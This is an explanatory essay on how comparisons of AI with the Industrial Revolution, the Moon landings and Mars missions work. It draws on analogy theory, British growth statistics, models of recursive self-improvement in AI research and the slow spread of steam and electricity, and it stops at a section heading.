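# Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, Moon Landings and Mars Missions: What the Comparisons Show and Where They Mislead

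## How a comparison carries a conclusion

People often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with an upheaval or project their audience already knows, such as the Industrial Revolution, the Apollo programme that landed Americans on the Moon, or a human journey to Mars. Some of these comparisons convey how large the effects of AI may be, or how soon they may come. Others support claims about what to do, such as how to organise research, how much to spend, or which dangers deserve attention now. In each comparison, the familiar thing is the source case and AI is the target case.

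Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs it as Google DeepMind, has drawn on both the Industrial Revolution and the Moon landings. On the 20VC podcast, he described the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He repeated the claim in a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published with a transcript. *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015) reports that he called DeepMind an "Apollo programme for artificial intelligence" in a lecture at the British Museum in November 2015. The International Business Times quoted nearly the same words from a Google event.

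Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

These remarks make different kinds of claim. Hassabis's sentence about the Industrial Revolution states how much change to expect and how quickly. His Apollo description groups DeepMind with projects that gather talented people around one ambitious and distant goal. Ng's Mars comparison concerned which problem to work on first, since he granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to threaten people, and in the same talk predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years.

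### The source cases and the vocabulary

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from about 1760 to about 1840. In those decades, manufacturers moved textile production from homes and workshops into mechanised factories, ironmasters switched from charcoal to coke, and steam engines began to replace water, wind and muscle power. In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA did so with Apollo 11 in July 1969, and made the sixth and last Apollo landing in December 1972. Only robotic craft have travelled to Mars so far. Readers can therefore check a comparison with the Industrial Revolution or Apollo against the historical record, but there is no such record for a comparison with a crowded Mars.

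Steam power, electricity and computing are general-purpose technologies, meaning they have uses throughout the economy. Many writers put AI in the same group. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons object that AI has applications almost everywhere, whereas a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do. Hassabis explained the idea in 2015 by contrasting it with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played noughts and crosses. AGI would be a "general learning system". The field has no agreed definition, and people differ over how many tasks a system must master and how well.

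In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then leading the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify without matching people at most tasks, provided its consequences were large enough. The definition also made the Industrial Revolution part of the vocabulary of people who study the long-term effects of AI. Saying that transformative AI will rival the Industrial Revolution therefore only repeats the definition, and leaves open whether any AI system will turn out to be transformative.

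### What crosses from one case to the other

The cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner's influential paper *Structure-Mapping* (1983) starts from the observation that counting shared features does not explain how people interpret analogies. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. It does not matter whether both are cylindrical.

Her theory treats each case as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object ("the sun is yellow"), while a relation holds between two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects of the source case, which Gentner calls the base, with objects in the target case. The person then drops the attributes and tries to apply the relations to the target. In the old comparison of the atom to the solar system, the sun pairs with the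 nucleus and a planet with an electron. The person infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

Not every relation carries over, however. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by what she calls systematicity, which is people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system, especially one bound together by causes or laws. In the solar system, the attractive force is F = Gm₁m₂/R², where G is the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and R is the distance between them. Force also equals mass times acceleration, so the lighter body accelerates more and circles the heavier one. Changing the masses therefore changes the orbits. The atom has a matching set of equations, with electric charge in place of mass in the formula for the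 force. Temperature is not in these equations, so people ignore it when they interpret the analogy.

This account helps to separate two uses of a source case. A scale comparison uses it only as a unit of size, speed or cost. A structural comparison predicts something about the target case because both cases supposedly work in the same way. Gentner does not draw this distinction herself, but one of her notes comes close. She writes that the sun being larger than its planets counts as a relation because both objects lie inside the domain. Comparing the sun with a typical star uses an outside standard, and people process the result as an attribute. "Ten times the Industrial Revolution" also measures AI against an outside standard. It resembles another of her examples, "She's a giraffe", which tells the hearer only that someone is tall.

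Two things can also share a structure while differing greatly in scale. Gentner points out that 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 is much closer to 2 than to 200, because the second number in each pair is double the first. A change could therefore follow the same course as the Industrial Revolution even if it were a hundred times larger, and being the same size would not guarantee that it did.

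Ng's remark is structural in this sense. Gentner discusses the poet A. E. Housman's line that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat. Housman was comparing a poet's relation to poetry with a terrier's relation to a rat, not poetry itself with a rat. Ng likewise compared robots with Martian settlers in only one respect, the relation between a person who worries today and a problem that cannot arise until much else has happened.

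### From a unit to a prediction

Speakers move from scale to structure without saying so, as Hassabis does in his Stanford conversation. He first offers the tenfold multiple as his own way of quantifying the change, calling it "probably an underestimate". Later he recalls conversations with economists who doubt the claim and ask where AI appears in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. "It's 10 times the Industrial Revolution," he answers. "Can we start planning for that now?" He is now using his estimate as a premise, though the economists dispute it.

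Part of that answer depends only on scale. If AGI does bring a change that large within a decade, governments have good reason to prepare, whatever the mechanism. But the economists asked about GDP, and a multiple doesn't explain why such a large change is hard to find in the figures. To answer them from the Industrial Revolution, a speaker would have to show that steam and machinery also spread for a long time before output rose much, and that AI is following the same path for the same reasons. Those are claims about factories, firms and investment, and the number ten is not evidence for any of them.

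The content of the plans raises the same difficulty. Planners would want to know whether wages will lag behind output and whether new occupations will absorb displaced workers. British history offers evidence on both points, and a listener who hears "Industrial Revolution" may well assume that AI will follow the same pattern. Hassabis's own forecast gives two reasons to be cautious about that assumption. He expects a world beyond scarcity and thinks no economic system yet tried would suit it, so he can hardly expect the economics of the 1820s to recur. He also expects the change to take a decade instead of a century. If British workers adjusted partly because children entered trades that their parents had never known, ten years would leave too little time for that.

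Gentner's experiments suggest why listeners accept such an inference. Her subjects wrote out what they took comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean. Judges who did not know the theory sorted each statement as an attribute or a relation, and most were relations. The subjects also gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons in which they had found the most relational content. People who hear that one thing is like another seem to look for a shared mechanism, and to think better of the comparison when they find one. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments did not test phrases of the form "ten times X" or measure how comparisons with Apollo or the Industrial Revolution affect an audience.

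The choice of source case is also biased. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, summarises research in which people tended to recall earlier cases that shared surface features with the new one and often missed cases with the same underlying structure, though other researchers later disputed these findings. Size and fame are surface features, so the first event that comes to mind may not be the most instructive.

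### When the conclusion follows

Structure mapping describes how people work out what an analogy means. Gentner says in a note that whether they should believe the result is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example in which the closer match supports the less likely conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But cold hinders life, so the ancient planet was more likely to have had it.

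In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a more useful way to judge an analogy, which sets the two cases side by side in columns. Horizontal relations are the likenesses and differences between the columns, and vertical relations are the connections, usually causal, within each one. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, because like Earth they orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These horizontal likenesses are real, but Jupiter shares all of them, which shows how little they have to do with the vertical question of what allows a planet to support life.

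The entries fall into three groups, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the source case but still unknown for the target. The conclusion of an argument from analogy always comes from the neutral analogy.

In Hassabis's Apollo comparison, as it stood in 2015, the positive analogy is that DeepMind had one very ambitious goal and, by Bell's count, almost 150 research scientists pursuing it. The negative analogy is that Apollo was a government programme with a public deadline less than nine years away, whereas DeepMind belonged to Google and Hassabis put human-level AI "many decades away". Success belongs to the neutral analogy, because Apollo reached its goal and nobody in 2015 could know whether DeepMind would.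 Hassabis used the comparison to describe his company's ambition, which the positive analogy supports well enough. Anyone who took it as a reason to expect success would also have to show that AI yields to concentrated effort as spaceflight did.

Hesse required a causal connection between the known likenesses and the conclusion, and she held that the two cases must not differ in any essential property of the source. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, and on Hesse's account they had to abandon the analogy when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. Her conditions are somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve other properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, although no known cause connected them to the attraction.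 Which properties are essential also depends on what is being concluded, so the philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the conclusion. He requires the source case to show a clear connection between the known likenesses and the feature being carried over. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference may prevent it.

A modest conclusion requires less similarity between the cases. Many analogies aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation, and some are useful even when the cases are very different. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several of their uses required no close resemblance. One of the works, by the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He concludes that developers should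 not rely on secrecy to preserve their lead while they postpone safety research until just before they build powerful AI. The argument holds despite almost every difference between a bomb and a computer program, because it requires only that valuable secrets leak in both cases. But it rests on very few cases, a weakness shared by any argument from Apollo or the Industrial Revolution.

For any comparison, a reader can ask what conclusion the speaker draws, which similarity that conclusion depends on, and whether the similarity holds. The same comparison can support one conclusion but not another. For example, the Industrial Revolution may be useful for judging how much change AI could bring but not for predicting what happens to wages during that change.

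## The Industrial Revolution as a unit of size

Hassabis has stated his comparison in more than one way. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) quotes him telling The Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis dropped the "maybe" and multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution".

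He did not say what he was multiplying. Impact has no unit, so anyone who wants a number has to pick something measurable that rose during the Industrial Revolution. The usual choice is output per person, which is a year's GDP divided by the population. Income per person is nearly the same.

### Readings of "ten times"

Suppose, as a round figure, that the Industrial Revolution doubled income per head in a century. Income then grew by 2^(1/100) − 1, or 0.7%, a year. To double in ten years instead, it would have to grow by 2^(1/10) − 1, or 7.2%, a year. The total increase would be the same size, but it would happen ten times faster.

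One way to make the Industrial Revolution ten times bigger is to multiply the gain in income by ten. A doubling adds 100% to income, so ten times the gain adds 1,000%, and someone who starts on $10,000 a year finishes on $110,000. Getting there in ten years takes growth of 27% a year. Another way is to count the Industrial Revolution as one doubling and expect ten of them in a row. Over the same ten years, income then doubles every year and ends 1,024 times higher, which puts the same person on just over $10 million.

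All of these fit what Hassabis said, but they describe very different decades. Growth of 7% has precedents. China's income per head rose at least that fast, on average, for about three decades while the country caught up with richer ones. No economy has doubled its income per head every year for a decade. His "hundred X" suggests annual doubling, because an economy that doubles each year instead of each century is growing a hundred times as fast. But "impact" more naturally means the size of the gain, and he may have had no calculation in mind.

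### The sum with British figures

Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, presents estimates that he and several co-authors built from records of farming, industry and services. Output per head in Great Britain grew by 0.44% a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, and by 0.74% between the 1800s and the 1850s. These rates compound to a rise of 80% over the century, so the round figure of a doubling is slightly too high.

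| What happens in ten years | Starting from a doubling in a century | Starting from British growth, 1750s to 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain | 2-fold, 7.2% a year | 1.8-fold, 6.1% a year |
| Ten times the gain | 11-fold, 27% a year | 9-fold, 25% a year |
| The same proportional rise, ten times in a row | 1,024-fold, 100% a year | about 360-fold, 80% a year |

Using the historical rate lowers every figure, but the readings still differ far more than the columns do. The choice between output per head and total output matters more. Britain's population nearly tripled over the same century, so its total output rose about fivefold. The same rise in ten years would take growth of 18% a year, and ten times the gain would take 45%. Writers on AI often reserve the term "explosive growth" for world output rising by 30% a year or more. Ten times the British gain in ten years is therefore below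 that threshold for output per head and well above it for total output.

Economic historians broadly agree that British growth was slow. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that it averaged 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, close to what Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated in 1992. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Broadberry and colleagues took their index of industrial production after 1700 largely from Crafts and Harley. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population, which rules out any growth per head in either.

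These rates are low by later standards. Output per head in the United Kingdom grew by 2.4% a year from 1950 to 1973, and at the same rate from 1995 to 2007. They were not high by earlier standards either. English output per head rose by 0.76% a year in the half-century after the Black Death and by 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century, slightly faster than in Britain between the 1800s and the 1850s. But England's population fell in both earlier periods, which left more land and equipment for each person. After 1750, Britain's output per head rose while its population was growing quickly, and output per head shrank less often and less severely. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution owed less to faster growth than to avoiding these setbacks.

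If he is right, a growth rate misses much of what was new. It is hard to say what ten times as much freedom from setbacks would mean, even though an economy can grow ten times faster than Britain's did.

### A larger unit

People who call the Industrial Revolution the biggest change in recorded history are usually thinking of its long aftermath. Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure that change in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a 2017 project that grew out of his research for Open Philanthropy. He looked for aspects of human well-being with estimates going back to 1000 BCE and chose six: life expectancy, output per head, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity (as a proxy for technology) and the share of people living in democracies. On his charts, all six turn sharply for the better after about 1800, and earlier changes look tiny by comparison.

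For world output per head he used estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, in 1990 international dollars. The figure stayed between about 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. That is at least a 33-fold rise in two centuries, most of it after 1900. Repeating it ten times faster would mean growth of 19% a year for 20 years, compared with 6% a year for a sped-up British century. A gain ten times as large over the same 20 years would need 33% a year. Nobody can seriously mean ten 33-fold rises in a row, which would multiply income more than a quadrillion times.

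Some of the other measures cannot be multiplied. Global life expectancy rose by about 36 years between its pre-industrial peak and 2000, so a gain ten times as large would add 360 years. Extreme poverty cannot fall below zero, and the share of people living in democracies cannot exceed 100%. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or the strength of social ties, so nobody knows how much those changed during the Industrial Revolution.

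He wanted to show that possible future developments differ enormously in importance, a more modest aim than Hassabis's and one that the evidence suits better. By the estimate he cites, a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. He argues that AI that could automate most human labour would very probably matter far more, though he doesn't estimate how much more. This conclusion would hold even if the data contained large errors.

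Using the Industrial Revolution as a unit of size also does not depend on what caused the change. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the trends after 1800, but calls the assumption "quite plausibly wrong". That doubt matters much more to the argument that AI could make the same thing happen again.

### If growth has jumped before

The economist Robin Hanson has described economic history as a sequence of exponential modes, in each of which output grows at a roughly steady percentage rate. Output grew much faster under farming than under hunting and gathering, and much faster again under industry. The transitions were short compared with the modes themselves. If that pattern continues, another mode may follow, with growth at many times the present rate, and AI is an obvious candidate for starting it. This comparison is structural because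 it treats the Industrial Revolution as one instance of a kind of event that can recur.

The pattern rests on two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two cases give little idea of how large a third jump might be, and no idea of whether one is due. Even the size of the last jump depends on the starting date. On Broadberry's figures, total output in England grew by 0.22% a year between the 1270s and 1700, and British output grew by 2.08% a year between the 1800s and the 1850s, more than nine times as fast. Another jump of that proportion would raise growth of 2% a year to 19%. But English output was already growing by 0.78% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century. Measured from that rate, the jump was less than threefold, and a repeat would raise growth from 2% to only about 5%.

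The Industrial Revolution may not have been a departure from the existing trend in economic growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) gathers several attempts to answer that question, including one by David Roodman, who built a model of economic history and asked how surprising the Industrial Revolution was under it. AI Impacts also made a rough check by plotting world output against its doubling time on logarithmic axes, and the Industrial Revolution fell almost exactly on the existing trend. On this account, growth had been speeding up all along as the economy got larger, and the acceleration became easy to see in the nineteenth century. AI Impacts calls its analysis very crude and says that it has not investigated the topic, so the result shows only that this account is worth considering.

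The evidence before 1800 is poor, which makes it hard to decide between steps and a smooth curve. DeLong's range of 90 to 200 dollars is well below the roughly 400 dollars, in the same units, that economic historians usually treat as bare subsistence. Other estimates put English income per head at around 1,000 dollars by the late Middle Ages. England was richer than most places, but average income cannot stay far below subsistence for centuries, so these researchers cannot be measuring the same thing. Some of the flat lines on Muehlhauser's charts are also his own reconstructions. He drew a slowly rising line for early life expectancy to represent what historians seem to believe, did much the same for poverty, and entered zero for democracy before 1800 because his source starts in that year.

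The claim that life changed enormously after 1800 still holds, since a thirtyfold rise would be huge even if the starting figure were wrong by a factor of three. The shape of the curve before 1800 is far less certain, and both Hanson's steps and the smooth alternative are claims about that shape. Explaining why growth sped up, and then examining whether the cause could operate again, would make a stronger argument.

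### People, ideas and output

One widely used explanation is a loop. More people produce more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of discovery that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A common way to write it is:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the amount added to it each year, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. λ is lower if researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances.

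Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows when β is above zero, because each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. Growth is steady when β is zero and speeds up when β is below zero, because each advance then makes the next percentage gain easier. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found β well above zero. Technology in those industries has kept growing because firms and governments kept adding research effort.

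Before industrialisation, better technology may have made the extra people possible. Suppose that a better plough or crop lets more people live at the same standard, so that population rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology doubles the growth rate, whereas with a fixed number of researchers it would halve it. Each quadrupling then takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the whole infinite series takes 2,000 years. No real economy could sustain this pattern indefinitely, but the calculation shows how growth that was imperceptible for millennia could become rapid within a few generations.

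Britain's record gives the story only modest support. The nearest available measure of A is total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land. Broadberry reports estimates that it grew by 0.49% a year from the 1640s to the 1690s, 0.31% from the 1690s to the 1830s and 0.36% from the 1830s to the 1860s. These estimates show no acceleration, but they are uncertain. A country can also use ideas from abroad, so one national series is a poor test of a loop that would have run across the world.

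The loop broke when birth rates in the industrial countries fell even as incomes kept rising, so better technology no longer brought a matching rise in the number of people to improve it. AI that can replace labour might restore the loop. Higher output would pay for more computer chips, the chips would run more AI workers, and some of those workers would produce ideas that raised output further. Writers including Roodman, Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have taken the possibility of explosive growth seriously for reasons like this.

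The number of chips can also grow much faster than the number of people. Britain's population grew by 1.34% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, a rate at which a population doubles in 52 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has recently doubled about every seven months. This shows that the number of AI workers, unlike the number of people, could keep up with very fast growth in output. It does not show that the loop is already running, because most of the expansion has been paid for by investors on the strength of their expectations.

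This version of the argument partly addresses the objection that history offers only two jumps. Whether the loop accelerates depends on λ, β and how well AI substitutes for people, and researchers can study all three in the present without estimating incomes in 1300. But the conclusion now depends on AI taking over nearly all the work in the loop.

### Tasks that stay slow

Suppose that making a product takes an hour of design and an hour of testing. If AI makes design ten times faster, the product takes 1.1 hours instead of two, and output per hour rises by 82%. Even if design becomes instantaneous, output only doubles, because every product still needs an hour of testing. Economists call a step like testing a bottleneck. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode, and warned that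 essential tasks that are hard to improve could prevent it. Charles Jones has returned to these weak links in his recent work.

Something similar happened in the Industrial Revolution. According to Broadberry's figures, output per worker rose between 1801 and 1851 by 1.23% a year in industry, 0.71% in services and only 0.10% in agriculture. Progress was rapid in mills and ironworks, but most people worked elsewhere, so the average for the whole economy was 0.74%.

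The same reasoning sets a demanding condition for Hassabis's multiple. If an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, output cannot rise elevenfold unless the tasks that stay at human speed originally took up at most one-eleventh of working time. AI would have to make the other 91% of work take almost no time, and do so within the decade. Producers and consumers can often switch away from slow tasks, which would relax the limit. Managers also have a strong reason to automate the slowest remaining step first, since it holds up everything else. A bottleneck therefore need not be permanent, but it could still last more than ten years, because construction, clinical trials and legal approval may take time however capable the software is.

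AI research has its own bottlenecks. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that such experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If every good idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Economists have tried to measure how far labour can substitute for these experiments, but the results are inconclusive. High-quality data could also run short, and AI agents may lack the judgment to choose promising problems. Evidence also suggests that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, so they may help less if the supply of computing stops growing.

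The usual reply is that a richer economy can spend more to overcome such limits. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this feedback, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for chips and data that improve AI again. They find that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even without automated discovery of better algorithms, though the acceleration would be slower and political resistance could interrupt it. They cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Productivity might also rise too slowly to pay for the next round of investment, which they describe as running out of GDP.

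### How strong the feedback is now

Much of this debate depends on a feedback loop that researchers can begin to measure. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute did not grow. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed one.

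The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They put the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI built by combining results from many tests. They have almost no direct evidence of how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, so they solve for the threshold value, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

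Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to see whether AI is near that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

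The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain, because plausible changes to the inputs would change both figures. Staff probably overstate how much Claude helps. In a wider survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for about a third of the cost, as in one estimate for model training, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by perhaps 3% per point.

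The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that it rises tenfold when all stages of development are included. Changing only this figure in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the more cautious figures of 2% to 4% would still be below it. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore seems more likely right than wrong, but it depends on quantities that only the AI companies could measure properly.

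An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether later points help more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' choices about research with those of its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% in April 2026. If each new point on the index helps more than the last, the latest points could be worth well over 9%. Forecasters still disagree about how likely a large speed-up is. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8% chance.

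The pace of AI progress does not show whether AI development has become self-amplifying. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), highly productive research can produce rapid progress even when feedback is too weak to amplify itself, and development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. When several organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if none of them would do so alone. A calculation based largely on one company's staff, such as the one above, could miss this.

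Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not produce a similar acceleration in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could become extremely good at writing and optimising code, where a computer can check the result within minutes, while improving much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A comparison with the Industrial Revolution depends on the broad capabilities, because the size of that revolution is measured by the output of whole economies.

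So far AI has had little visible effect on productivity. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These figures may understate the benefits, since people seem to value AI chatbots at considerably more than the companies earn from them. Steam and electricity also spread for decades before output rose much. Still, the expected gain is a little under 0.5% a year, about the rate at which British output per head grew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Achieving ten times the British gain in ten years would require growth of 25% a year.

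## How long steam and electricity took to reach output and wages

Steam and electricity took a long time to raise output, so AI's small gains to date do not show that it will stay unimportant. Many economists and computer scientists expect AI to follow the same course. Whether they are right depends on why the earlier technologies were slow, and the reasons differed between the two.

### Steam before and after 1830

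James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) reports that by 1830 Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam, no more than it got from water. Steam engines then made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Steam power reached about 2 million horsepower by 1870 and almost 10 million by 1907, so most of the growth came after what historians call the Industrial Revolution.

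Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam power added to growth in output per worker. He multiplied the growth of steam capital per worker by the share of national income that steam capital earned. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income. The extra engines raised annual growth by 3.9 × 0.004, or about 0.02 percentage points. He then added the savings from cheaper power, and made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

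| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine. His figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains from factories clustering together. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been large afterwards. If they were, steam's effect came even later than the table suggests.

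The engine caused much of the delay. Watt's design ran at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. High-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, were building high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but the design was not profitable in Lancashire's textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a typical Manchester mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

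Railways raised growth much sooner. The first major line opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and over the next twenty years railways added more to growth than steam engines in factories and mines did in any period. The delay was therefore 80 years if counted from Watt's patent, but at most a couple of decades if counted from the first major railway. AI's age also depends on the starting point. It is about four years old counting from ChatGPT and about seventy counting from the first neural networks.

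### Factories built around a shaft

Electric motors were useful much earlier in their history than steam engines, yet factories still gained little from them for decades. The economic historian Paul David discussed this delay in a short paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that measured productivity was growing so slowly when computers had spread so widely. David pointed out that someone looking at American factories in 1900 could have asked the same question about the dynamo, or electric generator. Electric motors then supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took another two decades to reach half.

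*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors had to replace. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the entire factory.

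An American factory first used an electric motor in 1883. For some years, owners mostly installed motors where the steam engine or water wheel had been and kept the shafts and belts. A motor at one Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity could bring power from a distant river, which was often worth paying for, but it did not change how people worked on the factory floor. Some owners then divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor.

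The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work moved and switch off idle ones. Without heavy shafting to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with clear space overhead for cranes. But an owner had to redesign the plant to get most of these benefits. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, quotes David's explanation that the delay occurred because replacing old plants was unprofitable while they were still serviceable.

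By 1929, electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing. Output per hour of work had grown by 1.3% a year before 1919 and grew by 3.1% a year afterwards. The change was sharpest in the 1920s, when the index that Devine uses rose from 187 to 322, or 5.6% a year. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, began to recover in the same decade. The timing fits David's account, though motors were not the only cause. Managers were also reorganising work, and the wider economy favoured investment in new plants.

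Steam was slow to affect output and wages mainly because the engines needed decades of improvement. Electricity was slow because factories had good electric motors long before they had buildings and routines to suit them. A technology that improves as quickly as AI may avoid a delay like steam's, but it could still be held back, as electricity was, by the time workplaces take to adapt.

### The argument for decades

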